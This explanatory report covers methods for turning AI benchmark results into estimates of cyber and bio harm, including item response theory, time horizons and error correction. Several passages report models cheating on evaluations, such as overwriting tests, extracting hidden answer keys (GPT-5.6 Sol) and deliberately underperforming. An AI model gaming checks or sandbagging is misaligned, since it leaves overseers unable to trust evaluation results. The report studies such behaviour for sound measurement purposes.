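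In any survey of this kind, both estimates must come from the same person with the same background information, so that only the test result changes. An analyst who applies the ratio to a different prior must agree with the forecaster about how the test relates to the harm, because the ratio mostly reflects that judgment. The test result must also be new to the analyst. Applying the factor of 5 today to a forecast by someone who already knows what o3 can do would count that result twice.

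### One broad question or many narrow ones

People disagree about whether direct forecasts are better than risk models like SaferAI's. The main argument for direct forecasts is that the parts of a risk model affect one another in ways the model ignores. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more people will take it up and existing gangs will attack more often. As losses grow, companies will spend more on security, and the gangs will run out of easy victims. Governments might step in. Defenders could use the same AI to find their own flaws first, although if they publish many fixes at once, attackers can learn where to look before everyone has installed them. Any of these effects could change the total harm by more than an error in the probability of a single step would. A specialist who estimates the total directly can allow for all of them, and can use everything known about an AI model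 instead of just its score on one or two benchmarks.

Supporters of direct questions also distrust the agreement that narrow questions produce. If experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. An analyst who asks only about the steps will miss this disagreement and publish their own way of combining them as though the experts shared it.

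One argument for narrow questions is that a specialist who estimates the total still relies on some model of the attack, but nobody else can inspect it. Two people may give different answers because they imagined different victims, which happened in SaferAI's pilot even with a narrow question. Specialists in SaferAI's workshops said that narrower questions were easier to reason about. Breaking the risk into parts also shows where it comes from, so a company can see which safeguard would help most, and researchers can replace a guess with a measurement when a good trial becomes available. Some older research on expert judgement found that people estimate better when they break a problem into parts, but it concerned quite different problems, and the gain could disappear when errors in the parts multiply. Halstead and Righetti also favour some decomposition but warn against too much, because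 simple models generally forecast at least as well as complex ones when data are scarce.

They used both direct forecasts and narrow questions. Their risk model estimates, for each of five classes of attacker from hobbyists to leading states, whether that class could launch a worm and whether anyone in it would want to. It then combines the classes and multiplies by the damage. The model implies that the new capability would add roughly $1–10 billion a year in expected damage. The authors and the median members of both groups of respondents mostly agreed on the total to within a factor of ten, but they disagreed substantially about which attackers it would come from. The narrow questions revealed a disagreement that did not show up in the direct forecasts, which is the opposite of what critics of narrow questions fear.

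The direct answers also depended heavily on how the question was worded. From the estimated chance of a $10 billion worm, the authors calculate baseline damage of about $2.4 billion a year for the median expert and $1 billion for the median superforecaster. When the same panel estimated the total damage from all such worms, including smaller ones, the medians were $15 billion and $10 billion. The smaller worms can explain some of the gap, but the authors expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage, and they find the higher figures implausible because the historical average is around $1 billion. Tiny probabilities of enormous losses probably contributed to the higher figures. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total.

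None of this answers the objection about missing effects. The authors limit their model to the first major worm because it's hard to predict whether that attack would lead to better security or to imitators. They also assume that AI gives defenders no benefit. The model's agreement with some of the direct forecasts is less impressive than it looks, since the authors supplied the damage figures in both cases.

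The comparison is rougher in biology. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), also by Righetti, uses a simple risk model to estimate how much AI could raise the annual chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. The chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and a study of the other practical steps also finds a significant effect. That 0.5-point increase is of the same order as the 0.95 points that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts added for a larger improvement in capability. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, but they were responding to Righetti's analysis rather than making independent estimates.

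If one method puts the annual risk at 0.3% and the other at 1.5%, ten years without an epidemic would favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only 1.13. A useful comparison therefore needs outcomes that happen often, such as the number of companies that ransomware gangs claim to have attacked each quarter, or how quickly criminals start using a newly published software flaw. Researchers could give a pool of specialists the same information about a forthcoming AI model and randomly assign half to forecast the total and half to estimate the parts. Both groups would make forecasts for several possible test results, and the researchers would score the forecasts whose conditions came true.

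Scores from enough quarters and several types of attack would show which method forecasts ordinary crime better. Extending that result to epidemics would require a further assumption. If the direct forecasts were more accurate mainly when gangs or their victims had changed their behaviour, modellers would also know which effects to add.

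## From test answers to an estimate of ability

Direct forecasts and step-by-step risk models both start from a test result, usually the share of tasks an AI model completed or the hardest task it solved. SaferAI's researchers suggested estimating an underlying ability from all the available results and asking experts about that ability instead. The standard way to estimate it is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. This method treats each answer as evidence about an unobserved ability, written θ, and takes into account which questions, or items, the model was given.

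### What percent correct assumes

The same model might get 60% on one set of questions and 30% on a harder set. An analyst therefore can't use percent correct to compare models that took different tests. Even within one test, percent correct gives a question that almost every model gets right the same weight as one that only the best models can answer.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that percent correct already depends on a theory of capability, though evaluators rarely state it. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus a random error. The errors average zero and are unrelated to ability, so they cancel out over a long enough test. Jo and Wilson doubt that errors behave this way for language models, whose results shift with the wording of a question, the sampling settings and the rest of the conversation. Most benchmarks contain only one wording of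 each question. If a model handles the style of the whole benchmark poorly, adding more questions in that style won't remove the error.

They want evaluators to state what they mean by capability, how it produces answers, and which sources of error they have allowed for. Otherwise, two analysts can draw different conclusions from the same answers without knowing why.

### Difficulty, discrimination and guessing

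Item response theory puts an AI model's ability, θ, and a question's difficulty, b, on the same scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer are θ − b, so an AI model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination a, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The three-parameter version adds a guessing rate c, the chance of success for an AI model with no relevant ability, which would be about 0.25 for a question with four options.

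If a question has discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 1, and a model has ability 0.5, the two-parameter version gives log-odds of 1.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.75 for a correct answer, which is a 32% chance. In the table, σ(x) stands for 1/(1 + e^−x), which converts log-odds to a probability.

| Version | Chance of a correct answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-parameter | σ(θ − b) | 38% |
| Two-parameter | σ(a(θ − b)) | 32% |
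| Three-parameter, c = 0.25 | c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b)) | 49% |

If the one-parameter version is true, the number of correct answers contains all the information the test provides about ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* gives this as one reason for the Rasch model's special status. Percent correct would then rank models that took the same test in the right order, although the gaps between their scores would still mislead. In the two-parameter version, questions with higher discrimination count for more, so two models with the same percent correct can differ in ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared the versions on eight benchmarks and rejected equal discrimination on all of them. Adding a guessing rate improved the fit on at most one.

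Nobody knows these parameters in advance, so analysts give the same questions to many AI models, record which answers are right and wrong, and search for the abilities and question parameters that make those results most probable. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, hold the question parameters fixed while improving the ability estimates, then hold the abilities fixed while improving the parameters, and repeat until the estimates settle. The calculation usually assumes that getting one question right doesn't make a model of a given ability more likely to get another right.

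The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change any θ − b, so it doesn't change any predicted answer. Analysts often set the average ability of the calibration models to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. An ability of 0.5 is then half a standard deviation above the average of those models. That value has no fixed relation to human skill or danger.

Once the questions have parameters, a new model needs to answer only some of them. For each possible θ, an analyst multiplies the probabilities of the model's observed answers, which gives a likelihood function for θ. The analyst can combine this function directly with a prior, which can't be done with the experts' mappings.

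### Information and saturation

How much a question reveals about θ depends on how close its difficulty is to the model's ability. In the two-parameter version, with P for the chance of a correct answer, the Fisher information is

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

For the question above, the information is 2.25 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.49. A question with the same discrimination but a difficulty of −2 gives the same model a 98% chance of success and has an information of only 0.05, so it takes about ten such questions to match the harder one. The standard error of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Twenty of the harder questions therefore give an error of about 0.3, while twenty of the easier ones give an error of about 1.0, which is as large as the typical spread between models. With a guessing rate of 0.25, the information from the harder question falls from 0.49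 to 0.24, because a correct answer may be luck.

A saturated test consists almost entirely of easy questions. Suppose an ability of 4 would be dangerous and an ability of 3 would not, and we want to compare two tests, each with 40 questions of discrimination 1.5.

| Ability | Expected correct, difficulty 0 | Chance of a perfect score, difficulty 0 | Expected correct, difficulty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
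| 2 | 38.1 | 14% | 7.3 |
| 3 | 39.6 | 64% | 20.0 |
| 4 | 39.9 | 91% | 32.7 |

A perfect score on the easy test is 1.4 times as likely from the dangerous model as from the one below it, so it barely changes the odds. A score of 33 on the hard test has a likelihood ratio of almost 10,000, if the formula is right and the answers are independent. A perfect score on the easy test does show that ability is above some modest level, since a model of ability 0 would almost never get everything right. But a company could give the easy test to every new model without learning which of them had become dangerous.

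Writing harder questions solves only part of the problem, because their difficulty also has to be estimated. If every model fails a question, analysts can't tell from the data whether its difficulty is 5 or 8, and the estimate drifts towards infinity. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues drop such questions. Analysts therefore know least about the difficulty of the questions that would be most informative about a dangerous level of ability, at least until some model starts to solve them.

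Where calibrated questions exist, choosing them to suit the model greatly reduces the number needed. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models, then tested other models by repeatedly picking the question that was most informative at the current estimate of θ. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this gave steadier results than a random selection with fifty times as many questions, and it better predicted how models would rank on a related benchmark. The better prediction came from using θ instead of accuracy, and the steadier results came from choosing questions adaptively. The tested models were open models partway through training, so the result supports the method but doesn't show that it works at the frontier, where hard calibrated questions are scarce.

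### Human time as difficulty

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses a similar formula but takes difficulty from people instead of estimating it from AI models' answers. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time a skilled professional needs for it. The chance that a model completes the task is

σ(β × (log h − log t))

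Here t is the time a human takes, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 would complete a four-hour task 23% of the time, and would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes. This fivefold gap is normal, since METR's 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. The horizon measures how much human labour a task takes, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as the length of time an AI can work alone.

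A specialist can picture a two-hour task more easily than an ability of 0.5, which makes the horizon attractive for questions about risk. But the horizon requires an extra assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced that assumption with a curve fitted to data from METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

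Nguyen and Fithian's version predicted success on unseen tasks better than a version of METR's formula with one slope for all models. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. When they rescaled the estimated abilities and plotted them, they got almost exactly METR's original chart, so METR's numbers may measure ability more reliably than they measure time.

Human time also seems to predict a model's success less well outside software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) estimates how often workers would accept a language model's output without edits on tasks from the labour market, and finds a fairly flat relationship between this rate and a task's duration. Small errors in the slope would therefore greatly change a horizon calculated from such tasks.

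When a test has few hard tasks, a strong model's estimated horizon can depend heavily on its results on easy tasks and on which tasks are included. After METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. In March, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, then recalculated it as though the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The estimate fell to 9 hours, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better. Failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the estimated horizon because there are few long tasks to constrain the curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the estimate to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them.

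### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates difficulty purely from AI models' results and treats each whole benchmark as a single item. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's discrimination. The estimates come from 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible pairings, but overlaps between benchmarks allow indirect comparisons. If models X and Y were tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, X can be compared with Z through Y. This allows comparisons between models from different years, even when no single benchmark is both easy enough for the older one and hard enough for the newer one.

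Epoch AI says its published index now covers 41 benchmarks. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* originally set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort scored 150. An index value means little by itself, so Epoch AI also publishes the curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142 and scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on the harder FrontierMath.

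Ho and colleagues' capability estimates predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85. This fit is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that the two measure the same thing, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so any two measures of progress will correlate.

Like other tests, the index has trouble with unsolved items. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the results on them come from models that score near zero.

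### One ability or several

Ho and colleagues use a single number for simplicity, but acknowledge that it can't fully describe what a model can do. Their prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. Such errors could be serious in a risk model, because an attack may depend on a skill at which the model is better or worse than its average.

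The Codex result on BountyBench may be an example of this, since Codex solved some hard tasks but failed most of the easy ones. That pattern would be very unlikely if the difficulty ranking were right and only one ability mattered. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use improbable patterns like this to detect models that deliberately underperform on some questions.

They also tested whether a single ability is enough to explain models' results. They collected responses from up to 192 models on benchmarks that cover refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that look harmful, and giving truthful answers. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too, so these gains and losses would partly cancel out in an average across the benchmarks. The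 benchmarks measure behaviour rather than dangerous skills, and hacking or laboratory work might need more or fewer factors. Hofmann and colleagues found that, on ordinary capability benchmarks, a separate scale for each benchmark worked better than a shared scale.

Even a single benchmark can measure several things at once. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions, using a statistical method with a term for how well each model suits each question. Two versions of the same small model differed by only 17 correct answers overall, but on one task, one version was about 30 percentage points better when the right answer was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C. When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of such tendencies from every model's score,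 two models with totals only 14 answers apart moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions. A hacking task with no answer options avoids the problem of letter preferences, but models may still differ in how well they suit the tools or the format.

An evaluator has to decide how abilities combine, as well as how many there are. In the usual version of item response theory with several abilities, they add up, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Jo and Wilson describe an alternative, the cognitive diagnostic model, in which a task can require every skill on a list. Suppose that an attack requires both writing an exploit and moving through a network unnoticed. A model with both skills might succeed 90% of the time, and a model that lacks either one 5% of the time, however good it is at the other. An analyst who assumed that the skills add up would overestimate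 the danger from a model that writes excellent exploits but always gets caught. Benchmark averages alone can't show which assumption fits the attack, which is a practical reason to state a theory of capability.

### AI models as test-takers

Exam boards can calibrate questions on thousands of people, whereas AI evaluators have tens or hundreds of models, many of them closely related. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and used the first half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions. In the second half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. With priors that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. An adaptive test built on the unadjusted estimates would have favoured questions that had looked discriminating by chance.

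Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add another test-taker. Their standard errors for the question parameters also assume that different models are independent. If ten of the models are variants of one original, the real uncertainty is probably larger. Repeated attempts can also be less informative than they look. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

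Question parameters can also change when the setting does. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) fitted all three versions to translated benchmarks with more than 100 models. It measured agreement between languages on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (identical rankings). For the two-parameter version on mathematics questions in 11 languages, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore fail to do so in Swahili. Takayama and Shimizu found systematic shifts in estimated ability between two ways of running the same benchmark, and define ability only relative to a benchmark and a procedure.

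### What a risk model can take from θ

If the questions are well calibrated, a risk model can use item response theory to place AI models that took different tests on a common scale, with an error bar for each ability estimate. In a Monte Carlo simulation like SaferAI's, each run could draw a value of θ from its distribution, so that the estimated damage would reflect uncertainty about ability. The error bar covers only the uncertainty included in the formula, which comes mainly from the limited number of questions. It doesn't account for poor prompting by the testers or a mistaken theory of capability.

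The ability scale has no built-in link to harm. If criminals succeed in 3% of attacks with a model of ability 1, they might succeed in 3.5% or 30% with a model of ability 2. Adding a thousand questions to the test would shrink the error bar on θ, but it wouldn't show which figure is right. Experts who are asked to estimate the link will need to know what ability 2 means in practice, for example from tasks that a model at that level completes half the time.

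## Noise and bias in scores, and what they do to inferred harm

The standard error of θ reflects the limited number of questions and assumes that every recorded pass is a real success. Scores contain other errors. Some are noise, which averages out over more tasks or attempts. Others are bias, which pushes the score in the same direction however often testers repeat the test.

### Few tasks and unrepeatable runs

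Cybench has only 40 tasks. If a model can solve half of all tasks of that kind, its score on a random 40 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so anything from 35% to 65% would be unsurprising. With 500 tasks, the standard error is about 2 points. When METR switched to its larger task suite and new testing software in January 2026, its time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, even though the models hadn't changed.

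A model can also get different results on the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each AI agent ten times with identical settings on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix. The gap between an agent's best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points. Results still varied with the temperature set to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Tiny numerical differences in the computation can still change a word early in a run, and the agent may then try a quite different solution.

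The standard deviation between runs was typically 1 to 2 points, and it would be about 3.5 times as large on a benchmark with 40 similar tasks. Noise in the average score falls only with the square root of the number of runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the study's estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

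Results on individual tasks are less stable than average scores. *AgentLens* (2026) tested one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. Sixteen of the cases passed in some runs and failed in others, but the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. This is a problem for SaferAI's method, which uses the hardest task a model can reliably solve, because one unstable task can change the result while the average barely moves. Rankings can also be more stable than scores. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), agents' scores had standard deviations of up to 3.9 points over three rounds, but their order changed little. A harm estimate depends on the score itself, so a stable ranking doesn't help much.

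Running a model more times on the same tasks can't replace adding new tasks, because its attempts at a given task usually either all succeed or all fail. Even among tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, only about a third gave mixed results, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### False passes and false failures

Some errors come from faulty tasks, which can make a model look more or less capable than it is. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an audit that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one benchmark's airline-booking tasks. In another benchmark, broken checks made performance on a group of web-browser tasks look 28% worse than it was.

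Contamination means that a model saw the answers in training or found them during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites one study in which agents found answers online for about 3% of benchmark questions. In another, 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) had relied on published solutions or overwritten the tests. Contamination through training data is harder to measure because developers rarely disclose exactly what they trained on. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble those in the test. A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that this could raise a time horizon considerably, because only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. The model might really have improved at those tasks, but less at others.

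Models also cheat in ways that don't require a published answer, such as altering the program that checks their work. *CheatBench*, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, gives agents opportunities to do this. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. The security company Gray Swan used different scenarios and got 4.1% for Opus 5.5, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Both tests are designed to tempt models, so these rates don't show how many passes on an ordinary benchmark are false. But the large differences between models mean cheating can distort comparisons as well as individual scores. *CheatBench* (2026) points out that a low rate shows only that the agent didn't take the opportunities offered, which doesn't prove it is honest.

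### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
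|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Under the usual rule, the top of the interval is eight times the bottom. Changing the rule from failures to successes multiplies the estimate by at least 24, so the choice of rule matters more than the sampling error. The intervals don't include this uncertainty, because each is based on a single scoring rule. If METR ran the same tasks many more times, it would get three narrower intervals around three different values.

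Each rule makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done about as well as on the remaining attempts, after allowing for task length. That assumption is doubtful if models cheat mainly when they are stuck. Leaving the attempts out also removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

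There is some case for counting the cheating attempts as successes in a cyber risk model. Breaking into a test environment takes hacking skill, and a criminal doesn't care whether an AI model follows the rules. But real targets don't contain a hidden answer key, so cheating on a programming task is poor evidence that the AI model could carry out a long attack. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the AI model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. In effect, it relied on a prior because the new data were ambiguous.

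*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update added tasks that take people far longer to complete. The longer tasks should narrow the intervals for strong models, but evaluators still have to decide how to score cheating.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that more data help only if they reduce uncertainty about how the observation relates to the claim. In their example, California published how often each company's self-driving cars had to return control to a human. The companies tested on different roads, so more miles of the same driving wouldn't have made their figures comparable. Similarly, repeating a benchmark doesn't remove the error caused by faulty tasks. If faulty tasks make a score 5 points too high and the run-to-run standard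 deviation is 1.5 points, the typical total error is √(5² + 1.5²), or 5.2 points. Averaging nine runs reduces it only to 5.0.

### Correcting for a faulty grader

A grader is the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. If testers know how often it makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall pass rate. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the grader passes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. The observed pass rate is a mixture of real successes and mistaken passes:

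observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives what statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and passes 30% of attempts, the true success rate is (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 25%. Out of 100 attempts, 25 succeed and the grader passes 22.5 of them, but it also passes 7.5 of the 75 failures. With the same grader, an observed rate of 70% corrects upwards to 75%, because there are fewer failures to pass by mistake and more successes to miss. An observed rate of 10% corrects to zero, because the grader would pass 10% of attempts even if they all failed. Tests of dangerous capabilities often have low pass rates,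 so even a fairly accurate grader's errors could account for all of the apparent successes.

Testers have to estimate the grader's error rates by comparing its decisions with trusted human ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of review comments made similar points. On 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. Correcting an observed rate of 30% with those values would raise it to about 32%. Checking the grader on a small sample can limit the precision of the whole evaluation. If testers estimate a specificity of 90% from 100 real failures, that estimate has a standard error of 3 points. This adds almost 3 points of uncertainty to the corrected 25%, even if the test has 10,000 tasks.

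The correction also becomes unstable when the grader is inaccurate. With sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so a 1-point error in the observed rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing the same error rates for several AI models assumes the grader is equally accurate on all of them. That assumption could fail for a stronger model if its wrong answers are more convincing.

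Many evaluations don't publish the information needed for this correction. Caban surveyed 55 papers, mostly on evaluating AI agents, and 26 reported no measure of grader agreement that accounts for chance. Even a published agreement figure isn't enough, because the correction needs the two error rates separately. Repeated gradings can also agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, a program that searches for the word "Paris" will always pass an answer saying that Paris is not the capital of France.

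### How noise flattens a slope

A different problem arises when analysts estimate the relationship between scores and harm from data. Suppose that researchers have measured how often attackers succeed with each of many AI models in realistic trials. On the log-odds scale, success rises by 0.9 for each unit of true ability, but the researchers know only each model's test score:

score = θ + error

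If the error is unrelated to θ, it is called classical error. Suppose that true ability has a variance of 1 across models and the error has a variance of 0.5. The scores then have a variance of 1.5. Noise spreads the models out along the score axis without changing their success in the trials, so the fitted line is flatter than the true one. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of score and outcome divided by the variance of the score. The error doesn't affect the covariance, which is 0.9 × 1, so

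estimated slope = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.6

This flattening is attenuation. It does not shrink as researchers add more models, although the slope of 0.6 becomes more precise.

With Berkson error, the true value varies around the recorded one, and the error is unrelated to the recorded value. This happens, for example, when an analyst records the average ability of an AI model family as the ability of every version in it. Berkson error adds scatter around a straight line but doesn't flatten the line.

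The flattened slope is still right for predicting outcomes from equally noisy scores. A score of 2 probably reflects some good luck, so the model's expected ability is two thirds of the score, or 1.33. Multiplying 1.33 by the true slope of 0.9 gives 1.2, the same as multiplying the score of 2 by the flattened slope of 0.6. If attackers succeed 2% of the time with a model of average ability, an increase of 1.2 in log-odds raises the rate to about 6.3%.

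The problem comes when testers measure a new model more precisely. With an error variance of 0.1, the appropriate slope is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. The predicted success rate for a score of 2 is then about 9.5%, and an analyst who still used a slope of 0.6 would underestimate it. A change of this size is realistic, because four questions as informative as the harder one in the earlier item response example would give an error variance of about 0.5, and twenty would give about 0.1.

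Both predictions also assume that the new model comes from the same population as the models in the trials. A frontier model usually doesn't, since developers expect it to be better than its predecessors. If models of its generation have an average ability of 2, a score of 2 needs no correction for luck. The right prediction is then 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, which corresponds to a success rate of about 11%.

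### Ways to recover the true slope

Regression calibration replaces each score with the expected ability of a model with that score, then fits the line to those values. In the example, analysts would move every score a third of the way towards the average, and the fitted slope would be 0.9. This works because the remaining errors are Berkson errors. Analysts need to know the error variance, as well as the average and spread of the models' true ability.

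Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates what the slope would be without noise in the scores. Analysts add more random noise, refit the line, and observe how the slope falls as the noise grows. They then extend that trend back to zero error variance. Here the slope is 0.6 at the original error variance of 0.5, 0.45 at 1.0, and 0.36 at 1.5. A quadratic curve through those points gives 0.81 at zero, which is closer to the true slope of 0.9 but still too low. Analysts don't need to know the distribution of true ability, but they must know the error variance and choose a suitable curve.

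A full Bayesian error model treats each model's true ability as unknown and estimates all the abilities together with the slope. It can allow for different test lengths and graders, and it carries the uncertainty into the harm estimate. But analysts have to specify distributions for the abilities, errors and outcomes, with priors for the unknown parameters. If the data contain little information about the error variance, its prior largely determines the slope. In this example, the slope is 0.6 if the error variance is assumed to be zero, 0.9 if it is 0.5, and 1.2 if it is 0.75. Analysts can't tell which is right from the scores and outcomes alone.

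All three methods therefore depend on an estimate of the error variance. Repeated runs on the same tasks show only the error that varies between runs, so analysts who rely on them will correct too little. Comparing scores on separate sets of tasks also captures the error from the choice of tasks. Neither comparison reveals a bias that affects every score equally.

### When error raises or lowers the harm estimate

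The effect of noise depends on where the slope came from. A slope fitted to noisy scores tends to understate the harm from a strong model that testers have measured well. SaferAI's experts estimate what attackers could do with a model whose ability they take as given, so their answers correspond to the true slope of 0.9. If analysts apply that slope to a noisy score of 2 without allowing for luck, they get a success rate of 11% for a model from the original population, when the correct figure is 6.3%. Analysts therefore have no reason to make elicited slopes steeper to correct for attenuation.

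Reporting the best of several runs also overstates ability. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs is typically about 2.3 points above the average.

Contamination and undetected cheating raise scores and make a model look more dangerous, while impossible tasks and poor prompting by the testers lower scores and make it look safer. If analysts fitted the line relating scores to harm using scores with the same bias, the error cancels. For instance, if cheating raises every score by 0.5, the fitted line shifts by 0.5 along the score axis, and predictions stay the same for a new model that cheats to the same extent. But a new model that doesn't cheat scores 0.5 lower than an equally capable model that does, so the analyst underestimates its risk.

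Noise can matter even when the ability estimate is right on average. When attacks rarely succeed, each further gain in ability raises the success rate by more than the last, so true ability above the estimate adds more expected harm than an equal shortfall removes. In the example with an error variance of 0.5, a model's true ability still has a variance of one third after the test. The expected success rate is then up to about 14% higher, in relative terms, than the rate at the best estimate of ability. A Monte Carlo simulation includes this effect if it draws ability from its whole distribution, but not if it uses only the best estimate.

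### Do losses of validity multiply?

Caban gives each of three successive stages of an evaluation a validity between 0 and 1: how well the tasks represent the capability, how closely simulated users or environments match real ones, and how well the grading agrees with an independent standard. He argues that the validity of the whole evaluation is at most the product of the three. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of their validity, the validity of the whole is at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

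Caban presents this limit as a conceptual model that he hasn't proved, and it can fail in a simple case. Suppose that true ability has a variance of 1 and each of three stages adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25. Each stage alone would have a reliability of 1/1.25, or 0.8, so the limit would be the product of the three, 0.51. But the combined reliability is higher, at 1/1.75, or 0.57. Multiplication is exact if each stage's validity describes how much that stage degrades the signal it receives, including the noise from earlier stages. Caban's three measures are a distance between sets of tasks and two different kinds of agreement coefficient, none of which describes this.

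The formula is also hard to apply. Caban tried it on five benchmark configurations and couldn't calculate a total for any of them, mostly because a fixed program does the grading and there is no second grader to compare it with. He recommends against basing important deployment decisions on scores with a total validity of 0.5 or less unless someone validates them independently, but that threshold isn't much use until evaluators can calculate the total.

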